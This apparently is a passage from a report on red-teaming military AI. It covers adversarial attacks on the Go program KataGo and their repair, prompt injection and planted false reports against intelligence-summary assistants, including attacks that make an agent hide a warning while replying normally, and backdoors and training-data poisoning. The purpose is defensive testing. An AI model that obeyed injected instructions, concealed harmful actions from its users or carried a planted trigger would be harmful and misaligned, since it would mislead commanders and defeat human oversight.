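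The computing budget also needs a limit, because with enough computing power anyone could train a better Go player than KataGo, and testers would learn little about KataGo's particular flaws. Training the main attacker took 2,223 GPU-days (one GPU-day is a day's work by one graphics processor, here an Nvidia V100). Wang and colleagues put that at 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and the later paper re-estimated it at 10%. Wang and colleagues also checked that the attacker was a poor player in general. They found that it lost to human amateurs, even though it beat KataGo, which beats professionals.

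Deciding when to stop training an attacker is harder. The main attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days and then abruptly found a strategy that worked, while other attackers levelled off and stayed there. Because the two cases look alike during training, a flat learning curve is weak evidence that the system is safe. Testers should fix the training budget in advance and divide it among several attackers with different starting points, because an attacker that settles on a mediocre strategy may never leave it.

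Before training an opponent, testers can run a search that takes less compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that trains no attacker and instead searches for situations in which a fixed policy fails.

### The first attacks on KataGo

Wang and colleagues' first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after only about 20 GPU-days of training. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules that computer Go programs use. The team then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program.

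A second attacker, trained against the repaired program, found a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game and often fell sharply only one move before the capture. This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans.

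More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which take more than an hour on a high-end home computer. The team could run only 50 games at that setting, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 58% and 84%.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to use its strategy without a computer's help. Pelrine used it to consistently beat a top-ranked KataGo bot online, even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, and also to beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each.

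### Repairing KataGo

Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences, each against attackers trained to beat it. The table gives the attackers' win rates at different search settings for KataGo. The attackers always used 600 visits. The last column also counts the training of any earlier attacker they started from.

| Defender | Attacker | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the defender's |
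|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attacker | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attacker, retrained separately | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of repair | Ninth-round attacker | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of repair | First new attacker | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
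| KataGo after nine rounds of repair | Second new attacker | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
| Transformer-based program | Retrained ring attacker | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The attackers' slightly larger search doesn't explain their wins against the defender at 512 visits. Three of the attackers still won between 55% and 91% of games against it when Tseng and colleagues cut their search to 64 visits.

#### Training on known attacks

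From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, had the program begin some of its practice games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. These games made up 0.08% of the total at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The original ring attacker's win rate fell to 0%. Retraining the attacker against the defended program brought its win rate back up to 92%, using 8% of the compute spent on the defence. Tseng and colleagues don't give the search setting for the 92% figure, and in the table, retrained attackers did worse when KataGo searched more.

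In February 2024, Wu added positions from two of the new attackers to KataGo's training. By May, the retrained ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's at 512 visits from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then retrained an older ring attacker against the May program for another 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo. This attacker learned to make KataGo build a bigger ring and won 56% of games even at 65,536 visits.

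A human who can defend against one ring attack can almost certainly defend against them all, but KataGo learned to handle each version without learning the general idea. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu suggests this is because rings are rare when the program plays itself and come in an enormous number of varieties, so practice covers few of them. An attacker will find one or two flaws more or less arbitrarily and stick with them, leaving many others undiscovered. If Wu is right, a red team that finds one flaw has learned very little about how many there are.

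#### The gift attack

The gift attacker found a flaw unrelated to rings. KataGo would needlessly give up two stones, apparently to capture one back. But Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier position, and the attacker had set up the board so that this rule blocked the recapture. A group of the attacker's stones that should have died then survived.

Wu points out that the same arrangement is usually harmless in real games, because the stones are played in a different order and the rule doesn't apply. The network's predictions did not change at all when Wu changed the rule. The trap is only two or three moves deep, so more search usually exposes it. The attacker's win rate drops sharply above 1,024 visits.

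A drone's policy could have a similar flaw if it depends on a rule that almost never matters in training, such as a no-fly zone that applies only at certain hours. An enemy who finds that rare case can create it on purpose.

#### Nine rounds of attack and repair

The second defence repeated the cycle. In each round, the defender played 18% of its practice games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. A new attacker then trained against the improved defender. After nine rounds, the defender could win all but a few percent of games against every attacker it had trained against, given enough search.

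Tseng and colleagues then trained the two new attackers in the table. The first started from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet discovered rings, and it never played against the defenders from the intermediate rounds. It still learned a ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the defender's compute. But at 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and the second new attacker did hardly any better.

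The ninth-round attacker won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It exploited an existing flaw that both new attackers had missed, so a tester with only those two might have concluded that the program was close to safe at 4,096 visits. The team made no repair after the ninth attack because it had run out of computing budget.

Finding the attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times as much compute as training the defender against them. An army that splits its compute equally between the two will therefore probably run out of new attacks to train against before it runs out of compute for training. The final defender was slightly worse at ordinary Go, losing 66% of games to the original KataGo when both used 4,096 visits.

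#### Changing the network

KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group of stones is safe, which would fail on a large ring. Tseng and colleagues instead built a program around a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. At 32,768 visits, the program played at about the level of the best humans.

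The original ring attacker, with no retraining, won 2.5% of games against the transformer program at 512 visits. A retrained version won 78% at 65,536 visits, so convolution was not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is training a program mainly against itself. The 467% in the table is high because the transformer program had little training. Retraining the attacker alone took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the program.

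Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report a more encouraging result in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. When they mixed the two kinds of network, the estimated chance of a successful ring attack fell from 70% to 24%. But they measured this on positions from 24 stored games and did not train an attacker against the new network.

KataGo has since released a transformer-based network. *AI Sensei's Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, says the new network misreads complicated fights less often. The published attacks predate this network, so they don't establish whether it is vulnerable. Its greater strength offers little reassurance, because Tseng and colleagues' transformer program became more vulnerable to the original attacker as it got stronger. In *Go Magic's David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited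 interview, Wu still lists circular groups among the things Go programs struggle with.

#### Could a person do it?

Pelrine also tried to copy the newer attacks, with mixed results. The team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the attempts move by move. The gift attack worked against KataGo at 1 visit, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. One retrained ring attack worked at 512 visits only after more than 20 attempts. The bigger ring worked on the third attempt, at 4,096 visits, and a ring attack also beat the transformer program at 65,536 visits.

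Military testers may find it useful to check whether people could carry out a trained attacker's tactic. If the tactic depends on timing or precision that no crew could manage, the enemy needs software to carry it out. If an ordinary driver can learn it in an afternoon, the threat model should include a whole battalion that knows it.

### What carries over to military systems

The method of training an opponent against a system also applies to military AI, as does the warning that strong average performance doesn't guarantee robustness. The 81% success rate in Go, however, doesn't predict how often a drone or an AI pilot would fail. Go should have been an easy place to build a robust system, because the rules are fixed, each turn offers a limited set of legal moves, and the programs are far better than any human. A drone that has beaten every scripted opponent in testing has less evidence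 in its favour than KataGo had.

The attackers in Go could also practise without limit against an exact copy of their target, which a real enemy may be unable to do. The rocket battalion has one captured drone, which it could fly repeatedly or, if its engineers can extract the software, copy into a simulator. An enemy without a copy would have to practise on a similar system and hope the tactic also works on the real target. This sometimes worked in Go. The ninth-round attacker had never trained against the December 2023 KataGo but won 36% of games against it at 4,096 visits.

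The search settings correspond in practice to the time and computing power a vehicle has for each decision. A small drone can't carry the hardware for a long search, and an AI pilot in a close fight doesn't have time for one. Testers should therefore run the system on the computer it will carry, at the speed it will need. They should also let the attacker try to rush it, for example by presenting several trucks at once.

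#### When the simulator is wrong

Go software reproduces Go exactly, but a flight simulator only approximates flight, and an attacker will exploit the simulator's errors as readily as those of the system being tested. Even in Go, some attackers exploited the test setup. The attacker that dragged games out to the move limit exploited the test's scoring. One of the later ring attackers opened with several passes, which worked for black only because a setting stopped KataGo from passing in reply.

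Suppose a simulator underestimates how much speed an aircraft loses in a tight turn. An attacker trained against an AI pilot could learn to win with turns that no real aircraft can make. The army would then waste months repairing a weakness that doesn't exist, and might make the pilot worse at real combat. Real weaknesses that are missing from the simulation are harder to notice. If the simulator leaves out the half-second delay on a radio link, no amount of training will teach an attacker to exploit it. The lower bound on exploitability therefore applies only to the simulated contest.

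Testers can reduce the first problem by training the attacker across a range of plausible simulator settings. They can then try the best attacks in a second simulator built by a different team. An attack that works in only one of them is suspect. Addressing the second problem requires people who know the real equipment to list what the simulator omits, and a human red team to try those things in the field.

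Wargaming agents, which choose moves for one side in a simulated campaign, are probably the most exposed to such errors, because designers write the rules that decide who wins each battle. If the rules leave out fuel, the attacker will learn to send tanks farther than real ones could go without refueling. Experienced officers should read the winning plans and reject any that a real force could not carry out.

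#### Hidden information

Both Go players see the whole board, so the attacker could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. In a military contest, each side sees only part of the scene. The battalion doesn't know exactly where the drone is, what it has seen, or what it has stored in memory. Ding (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that a policy can depend on the whole history as well as the present, so a copy of the drone's software isn't enough to predict its next move.

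This mistake is easy to make in a simulator, because the software tracks every object's position and can accidentally pass that information to the attacker. Testers could instead train two attackers, one that receives only what the battalion can observe and one that also receives the drone's position. Suppose the first gets a launcher across 40% of the time and the second 90%. The drone's safety would then depend heavily on staying hidden, and if the battalion had a cheap acoustic sensor, that could be more dangerous than a stolen model.

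Some training methods are designed for situations with hidden information. Tseng and colleagues mention programs for poker and for Stratego, a board game with concealed pieces, that are trained with the aim of playing in a way no opponent can exploit. They suggest that such methods may produce more robust policies than ordinary self-play. To find out whether this is true of its own system, an army would have to train new attackers against it.

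#### Allies and bystanders

The formula for exploitability assumes two sides with exactly opposite goals. Many military systems also have to work with friendly units or avoid neutral ones, and a purely hostile attacker doesn't represent either well. Suppose the drone scouts ahead of a friendly convoy, and testers train a policy for the convoy's drivers that minimises the drone's score. The drivers will learn to park across the road. No drone could do well with such partners, so testers would learn nothing about this one.

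Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage. They prevent it by letting the attacker choose a policy a only if a is a best response to some partner policy π′, written a ∈ BR(π′). This rules out a driver who blocks the road, but allows one who turns left at every junction, expecting the drone to have scouted the left-hand road, because turning left would be right with a different drone. If the convoy runs into trouble because the real drone scouts on the right, the engineers have found a misunderstanding they can fix.

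Lauffer and colleagues tested the idea in simple cooperative games, so its value for convoys is unproven. In a scenario with both friends and enemies, testers would apply the condition to friendly and neutral players and let the enemy be as destructive as its budget allows.

#### Few real flights

A thousand games of Go require only computing time, but a thousand 20-minute attempts to get a launcher past a real drone would take 333 hours, or about two weeks of flying day and night, not counting any training. Armies will therefore have to train attackers in simulation and use real flights to confirm the results.

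Suppose an attack succeeds 80% of the time in the simulator and the army can afford 20 flights. If the attack works on 14 of them, the true rate is probably between about 46% and 88%. This estimate is imprecise, but it is more than enough to show that the flaw is real, provided ordinary driving succeeds much less often on the same test range. If the attack fails on all 20, testers should check the simulator before trusting its other results. The flights cover only the attacks that testers choose, so some should be set aside for a human crew who have studied the simulated attacks and can improvise.

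## Testing language models used for intelligence and planning

The rocket battalion can also try to deceive the headquarters that receives the drone's reports. Suppose officers there use a language model to read patrol reports, intercepted messages and local news, and to write the commander's morning summary. If the battalion can make the model leave the launchers out of the summary, it matters much less whether the drone saw them. To do that, the battalion needs a way to put text where the model will read it.

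### Where outside text enters

Armed forces mostly use language models to condense text that nobody has time to read. Maven processes about 6 million pages a day for intelligence and operations, according to officials cited in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). Reading them at two minutes a page would take 25,000 people working eight-hour days, so staff can check the software's output but not most of the text it processes.

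US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built several such tools during the Iran war. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes one that picks out and summarises the State Department cables most likely to affect the command's work. Another summarises the past day's movements for the commander in about 15 seconds, which used to take four or five people hours.

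GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal, had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom AI agents by July 2026, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the portal at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). By default, GenAI.mil checks its answers against stored Google search results. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some service members worry this could corrupt its data.

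Some tools take in very little outside text. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes Staff Sgt. Star, a chatbot for Army recruiters that draws only on approved guidance. Published accounts of all these tools are brief, so the last column below is inferred from the kind of text each tool takes in.

| Tool | What it reads | How an enemy's text could get in |
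|---|---|---|
| Cable summaries | State Department cables | Cables may quote foreign officials and newspapers |
| Daily movement summary | Records of aircraft and cargo | Foreign ports or contractors may fill in some records |
| GenAI.mil | Users' files and stored search results | The enemy publishes a web page and waits for Google to index it |
| Maven | Intelligence reports and other text | Reports may include captured documents or intercepted messages |
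| Staff Sgt. Star | Approved Army guidance | Somebody would have to alter the guidance |

### Hidden instructions and false reports

Prompt injection works because the text a model receives does not reliably show who wrote which part. The model may follow an order in a captured letter as if the officer using the model had typed it.

The battalion can also mislead the model without giving it instructions, for example by inventing twenty villagers who post online that they saw the launchers drive east. A filter for hidden instructions will find none, and even an accurate summary of the posts will mislead the commander. If the posts mention a brigade that doesn't exist, the model may make up details about it. On the 2025 benchmark that Kane and Chaudhry cite, leading models invented answers about nonexistent things up to 94% of the time, though newer models may do better.

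Propagandists already plant material where chatbots will find it. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that tried to make AI models repeat Russian disinformation. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, later found popular chatbots citing websites associated with the network. This doesn't establish how often chatbots cite such websites, or whether any of the material has reached a military system. The same pages could also end up in a model's training data, which would require different tests.

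Prompt injection and false reports need separate trials because a fix for one may not fix the other. To test for false reports, the red team can give the assistant three genuine reports that the launchers are in the west, then add planted reports that they are in the east, one at a time, and record how many it takes to change the summary. Twenty copies of one rumour should count as a single source, so if the summary changes at the fifth copy, the assistant is treating copies as separate sources.

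### When the model can act

If a model only writes summaries, the harm from a hidden instruction depends on what the reader does next. If the model can also use tools, such as an email account or a drone's tasking system, the instruction can do damage before anyone reads the output. ExecutiveGov describes two experiments. In one, an injected document made ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account, and in the other, researchers hijacked a smart home.

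An agent with broad access can also reveal information that no single document it reads contains. A software executive quoted by MeriTalk gave the example of a system that combines maintenance, supply and deployment records to work out which units will be least ready for action in the next 60 days. Nobody has written that assessment down, so a test that only checks whether the agent leaks existing files would miss it.

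In September 2026 an official complained that GenAI.mil couldn't work inside an email inbox, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The same official couldn't build agents on government systems, which seems inconsistent with the 100,000 custom agents reported in July. "Agent" probably covers everything from a chatbot with saved instructions to software that acts on its own, so testers should list the tools each agent can use and ignore its label.

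Those limits may not last. According to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026), Agent Network, one of the Pentagon's flagship projects, is developing agents for everything from campaign planning to carrying out the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to attacking it). An assistant that was tested only as a summariser needs new tests when engineers connect it to a tool.

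Removing a language model's tools doesn't always make it safe. It can still write a false summary, and one that leads to a strike on a farmhouse does much more harm than an email that an agent sends by mistake.

### Defining harm and mapping the inputs

The testers should first list the outcomes they want to prevent and the places where the battalion could plant text. For the headquarters assistant, the list might begin like this.

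| Harmful outcome | Where the battalion plants the text | How testers detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The summary omits a launcher | An intercepted radio message | Compare the summary with a list of facts it must contain |
| The summary puts a launcher 40 km from its real position | Posts on a local news site | Compare the two positions |
| The assistant sends the drone to another road | A captured document | A program checks the drone's orders |
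| The assistant emails reports to an outsider | An email attachment | A program checks the outgoing mail |

Testers need to score each combination of outcome and input separately, because an average across inputs would be of little help to the army in deciding which ones to close. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's published attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 0% to 78.6%, depending on where the attack entered.

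*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reports success rates for five kinds of malicious task. They ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's five largest files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but attacks did better than average at making the agent download and run a malicious script, which can give an attacker control of the computer. Attacks that tried to steal the files succeeded less often, though one success would do far more damage than a harmless email.

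The testers should also run the assistant without any attack and record how often each harmful outcome occurs. If the assistant already leaves out 8% of launchers, an attack that raises the figure to 10% has had very little effect.

### From known attacks to new ones

CAISI published those results in January 2025. It had tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to this kind of attack. The tests used AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks described earlier. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then organised a red team to write attacks for this model, and the best of those succeeded 81% of the time.

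The red team wrote its attacks using one random group of tasks and measured them on another, so it had not simply fitted them to the test. The attacks also worked in three simulated environments they were not designed for. But both percentages are for the best attack of their kind against a single model that is now old, so 81% does not predict how a current model would do. The result still matters because only the attacks had changed, as with the twelve broken defences.

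CAISI also repeated each of its five malicious tasks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The battalion could make 25 attempts by planting 25 documents, or by planting one that 25 assistants read.

An enemy usually can't see the assistant's summary, so it won't know which attempts worked. But it can practise on the public versions of ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini before planting anything. The military versions may behave differently, so the red team should develop some attacks on the public version and record how many still work on the headquarters assistant.

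### Attacks that hide themselves

In most scenarios in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and also gave the user a reply with no sign of it. In one example, a user asks for urgent emails, and a planted marketing message makes the agent mark a warning about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the list. Such concealment matters a great deal for intelligence work, because an agent at a headquarters could omit a warning of an attack in the same way.

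A program checked what the agent had done, and an automated judge scored its reply from 0 to 10. About 16% of attempts made Gemini 2.5 Pro take the harmful action, and its reply passed in roughly half of those cases. When Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its reply passed 24% of the time. Anyone reading only the replies would therefore have missed many successful attacks. The organisers had not calibrated the judge's pass mark on the contest data, so military testers using a similar judge should have people recheck a sample of its verdicts.

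The contest let entrants see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for scoring. They succeeded in 3.2% of all attempts but in 12.8% of those they submitted. An enemy who can rehearse on a similar model will also discard failed attacks, so the higher figure may be the better estimate of how often the attacks it plants would succeed.

The results also suggest that a red team should start with attacks that have beaten strong models. When the organisers reran a selection of successful attacks, the 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on every other model between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten weaker models worked much less often on stronger ones. However, the attacks that carry over best are not public. The organisers gave the full set to the UK AI Security Institute and to CAISI, which says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming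 Competition* that it will use the data to improve its tests. An army that wants a strong starting set should ask one of these two bodies before downloading a public set.

### Results for 2026 models

Newer models resist prompt injection better, but the size of the improvement varies widely. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from a benchmark of indirect attacks. The last column below comes from OpenAI's own tests, as reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

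| Model | Benchmark, 1 attempt | Benchmark, within 15 attempts | OpenAI's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | – |
| Muse Spark | – | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect attacks | – | – | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 30.4% | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 43.9% | 2.94% |

OpenAI's three models ranked in opposite orders on the two sets of tests. Luna did best in the company's tests and worst on the benchmark. Part of the difference may come from repeated attempts, since a model can resist most single attempts and still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. An army choosing between the models would have to test each one with the army's own documents and tools.

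OpenAI also tested attacks typed directly into the chat, and about 0.05% of those succeeded against Sol. The indirect attacks succeeded about 75 times as often, so a red team that only types hostile prompts into the assistant will miss most of the danger.

Even a low attack success rate can matter when a system processes as many pages as Maven. If one in every million of Maven's daily pages carried a planted instruction, that would be six pages a day. At the 3.1% single-attempt rate for Sol, an attack would succeed about every five days. At the 0.2% rate for Opus 5, one would succeed about every twelve weeks. The benchmark attacks were not written for Maven, so these figures illustrate the scale and are not predictions.

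They also indicate how much can change when one model replaces another. A senior official told Vincent that by September 2026 the Pentagon had moved Maven off Claude after a contract dispute, and that Maven's users were working with ChatGPT and Grok.

### The evaluation system the Pentagon wants

Repeating all this by hand for every new model would take too long. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to propose a common testing system. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026) describes the programme, called MYSTIC DEPOT. The system should work with any vendor's model and run on classified and unclassified networks, including those with no outside connection. Companies had until March 24 to respond.

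The agencies also wanted new benchmarks built around military tasks. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* reports that these should break each mission into measurable tasks and be hard for developers to game by tuning a model to the test. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* explains that new benchmarks are needed because common ones use fixed sets of questions, so a high score is weak evidence of how a model will do when the situation keeps changing.

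The request asks for automated red teaming, "including the execution of adversarial prompts and attack patterns". A company could meet this requirement with a stored list of prompts and attacks, but that would repeat the mistake that led to CAISI's 11% figure. A useful system would need both automated and human attackers that adapt.

The system should also simulate networks that are slow, unreliable or jammed. The agencies list this separately from red teaming, but an enemy that practises electronic warfare can jam the network and attack the model at the same time. Suppose the headquarters assistant normally checks a report against drone footage and two other sources. If the battalion jams the drone's link, a planted document may be the only report left. Testers should rerun their best attacks with each source cut off in turn, and check whether the assistant warns the officer that it has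 lost one.

### Testing the people as well

Peck reports in Military Times that the Defense Innovation Unit also wants to know whether people and AI do better together than either does alone. Two years earlier, *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), from the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO), called testing the person and the software as one unit "even more vital" with generative AI.

If a share s of attacks corrupts the assistant's summary, and officers approve a share m of the corrupted summaries, then s × m of the attacks succeed against the whole team. Suppose s is 10%. Officers with ten minutes per summary might approve 40% of the corrupted ones, so 4% of attacks would succeed. With one minute per summary, they might approve 85%, and 8.5% would succeed. A test of the model alone would give 10% in both cases.

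To measure m, testers can give officers a mixture of sound and corrupted summaries. They also have to count the sound summaries that officers reject, because an officer who rejects everything will catch every attack but make the assistant useless. Corrupted summaries should be rare, because if half of all the summaries are false, officers will soon suspect every one, which they wouldn't do in their normal work. If one in 50 is corrupted, testers need 1,500 summaries to include 30 corrupted ones. Reading them all takes 25 hours at one minute each, or 250 hours at ten minutes each.

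Some officers should do the same work without the assistant, for comparison. The assistant might help enough on ordinary days to justify the risk of an occasional successful attack, or officers might do just as well without it.

#### Fluent answers

Kane and Chaudhry argue that officers may defer too much to a model that writes well and supplies exact coordinates and ranked targets. They say this tendency, called automation bias, is well documented in research on people working with machines, but they give no measurement of it among Maven's users. They also warn that officers may instead stop trusting and work around a system whose failures nobody has mapped.

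Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe, wrongly, that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The system had combined intercepted signals with open-source data. The article doesn't say that anybody planted the data, but the case suggests that analysts can accept a system's wrong answer and the military can come close to acting on it.

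Testers can measure the effect of fluency by giving two groups of officers the same false claim. One group reads it in polished prose with exact coordinates, and the other reads it as a rough note with its sources attached. If officers approve the polished version much more often, the developer should change how the assistant presents its answers.

#### Review at high speed

Whether officers have time to check each target properly depends on how many officers there are. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. If a proper check takes half an hour, checking them all would take 171 hours a day, or 15 people working twelve-hour shifts. The roughly 1,000 targets of the first day would need 42 people, and the 5,000 a day that Manson says Maven can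 now handle would need 208.

A large headquarters could find 15 reviewers, so high tempo doesn't by itself make human review worthless. The published figures don't include the number of people who checked the targets or how long they took. Staff may also have checked many of the opening day's targets before the war. Testers should run the review at the highest rate the army plans to use, with the number of reviewers it will have, and check whether m rises towards the end of a shift.

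An officer who sees only the assistant's summary can't tell whether it has left out a launcher, even with more time. The four or five people who used to compile Transportation Command's daily report might have noticed a missing aircraft, because they had handled the records themselves. An army can recover some of that protection by having one analyst read a random sample of the original reports and write a summary before seeing the assistant's. In the test, the red team shouldn't know which reports the analyst will read.

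## Testing for tampering with training data and supplied models

The attacks on the headquarters assistant all begin after the model is finished. An enemy can also tamper with a model earlier, by corrupting its training data or altering the model itself at the supplier. The army may then buy a drone or an assistant that does well in every trial described so far but has a weakness that only the enemy knows how to exploit.

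### How a backdoor gets in

Bulk poisoning is usually easy to notice because accuracy drops. ExecutiveGov cites research in which poisoning 3% of the training data lowered accuracy by 11%. A backdoor, however, can leave accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged.

Suppose an intruder adds 200 pictures to the reconnaissance drone's training archive, each showing a launcher with a white cross on the roof and labelled "tractor". A large model has enough parameters to fit the mislabelled pictures as well as the correctly labelled ones, so it learns both to recognise launchers and that a white cross means a tractor.

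An accuracy test won't reveal the backdoor if no test picture contains a white cross. If a share q of the pictures contain one, the backdoor can lower the measured accuracy by at most q. It can even raise the score if the held-out data come from the same archive and include some of the false pictures, because the answer "tractor" is then marked correct for those pictures. Testers should therefore use pictures that different people have collected and labelled.

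As with the disguised boats described earlier, the enemy may be able to tamper with the training data without an intruder. The rocket battalion could have tractors drive around under orange tarpaulins wherever the army's drones fly. Every label would be correct, but the model might learn that an orange tarpaulin means a tractor, and the battalion could then disguise a launcher by covering it with one.

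An attacker with access to the finished model can plant a trojan without touching the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes a method that edits a language model's parameters directly, using only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. In many cases, the trigger then worked nearly every time. An audit of the training data would not detect this kind of tampering.

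The final report of TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research office, describes many kinds of trigger that its test team planted. A patch on one zebra made a detector miss that zebra but still find the others in the picture. A colour tint over a whole image also worked as a trigger. In a driving simulation, when other moving objects flanked or followed a vehicle, it headed for an obstacle it normally avoided. An enemy could set off a backdoor like that with two ordinary trucks.

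### Why nobody can try every trigger

Suppose testers somehow know that the trigger is a 3 × 3 pixel patch, that each pixel has one of 8 colours, and that the patch can be anywhere in a 200 × 200 pixel picture. There are 8^9, or about 134 million, possible patterns and 198 × 198, or about 39,000, possible positions. Trying every pattern in every position would take about 5 trillion tests. At 1,000 tests a second, testing one picture would take roughly 167 years.

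Real testers know much less. A patch of 4 by 4 pixels has about 281 trillion patterns, and trying them all in even a single position would take 8,900 years. If the trigger works only on launchers, a search using pictures of trucks would never find it.

A trigger that has to work in the field may be easier to find. A drone sees a launcher's roof from many positions, so the enemy needs a pattern that works from most of them. If the 3-by-3 patch worked anywhere in the picture, testers could keep it in one place and try all 134 million patterns in about 37 hours. They can also use the gradient, as an attacker would, to work backwards towards a pattern that changes the answer. This method, called trigger inversion, was arguably the most successful in TrojAI. But it assumes that the trigger is small and consistent, and a tint over the whole picture doesn't fit that assumption.

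### The 250-document study

With a language model, an attacker could plant poisoned text on public websites and wait for a developer to collect it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) measured how much text this would take. The team, which included the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary writing, then the trigger, then several hundred random word fragments.

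With 250 documents, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, but the attack failed with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. This contradicts earlier researchers' assumption that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models very hard to poison.

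Reading samples of the training text is unlikely to uncover any of the 250 poisoned documents. They averaged 1,680 word fragments each, and the largest model's training text would fill about 155 million documents of that length. An auditor who read 10,000 documents at random would have about a 1.6% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

However, the planted behaviour was very limited. An officer would notice an assistant that wrote gibberish, and teaching a model to leave one enemy unit out of a summary may take more examples. In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues planted backdoors that made a model switch from English to German or, during later fine-tuning, obey harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. But further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, and the researchers did not test whether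 their backdoors would survive the training developers normally do before release. ExecutiveGov's statement that 250 documents can compromise a model "of any size" also goes beyond the evidence, because the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters.

### How well TrojAI's detectors worked

Between 2020 and the end of the programme, TrojAI's test team built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Research teams wrote programs to identify which models had backdoors, and the test team ran these programs on models the research teams had not seen.

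The main score, AUC, is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table gives the best trigger-inversion scores from 17 competition rounds in which teams used the method.

| Type of model | Rounds | Best score in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
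| Object detection | 2 | 0.93 and 0.96 |
| Smaller language models | 5 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
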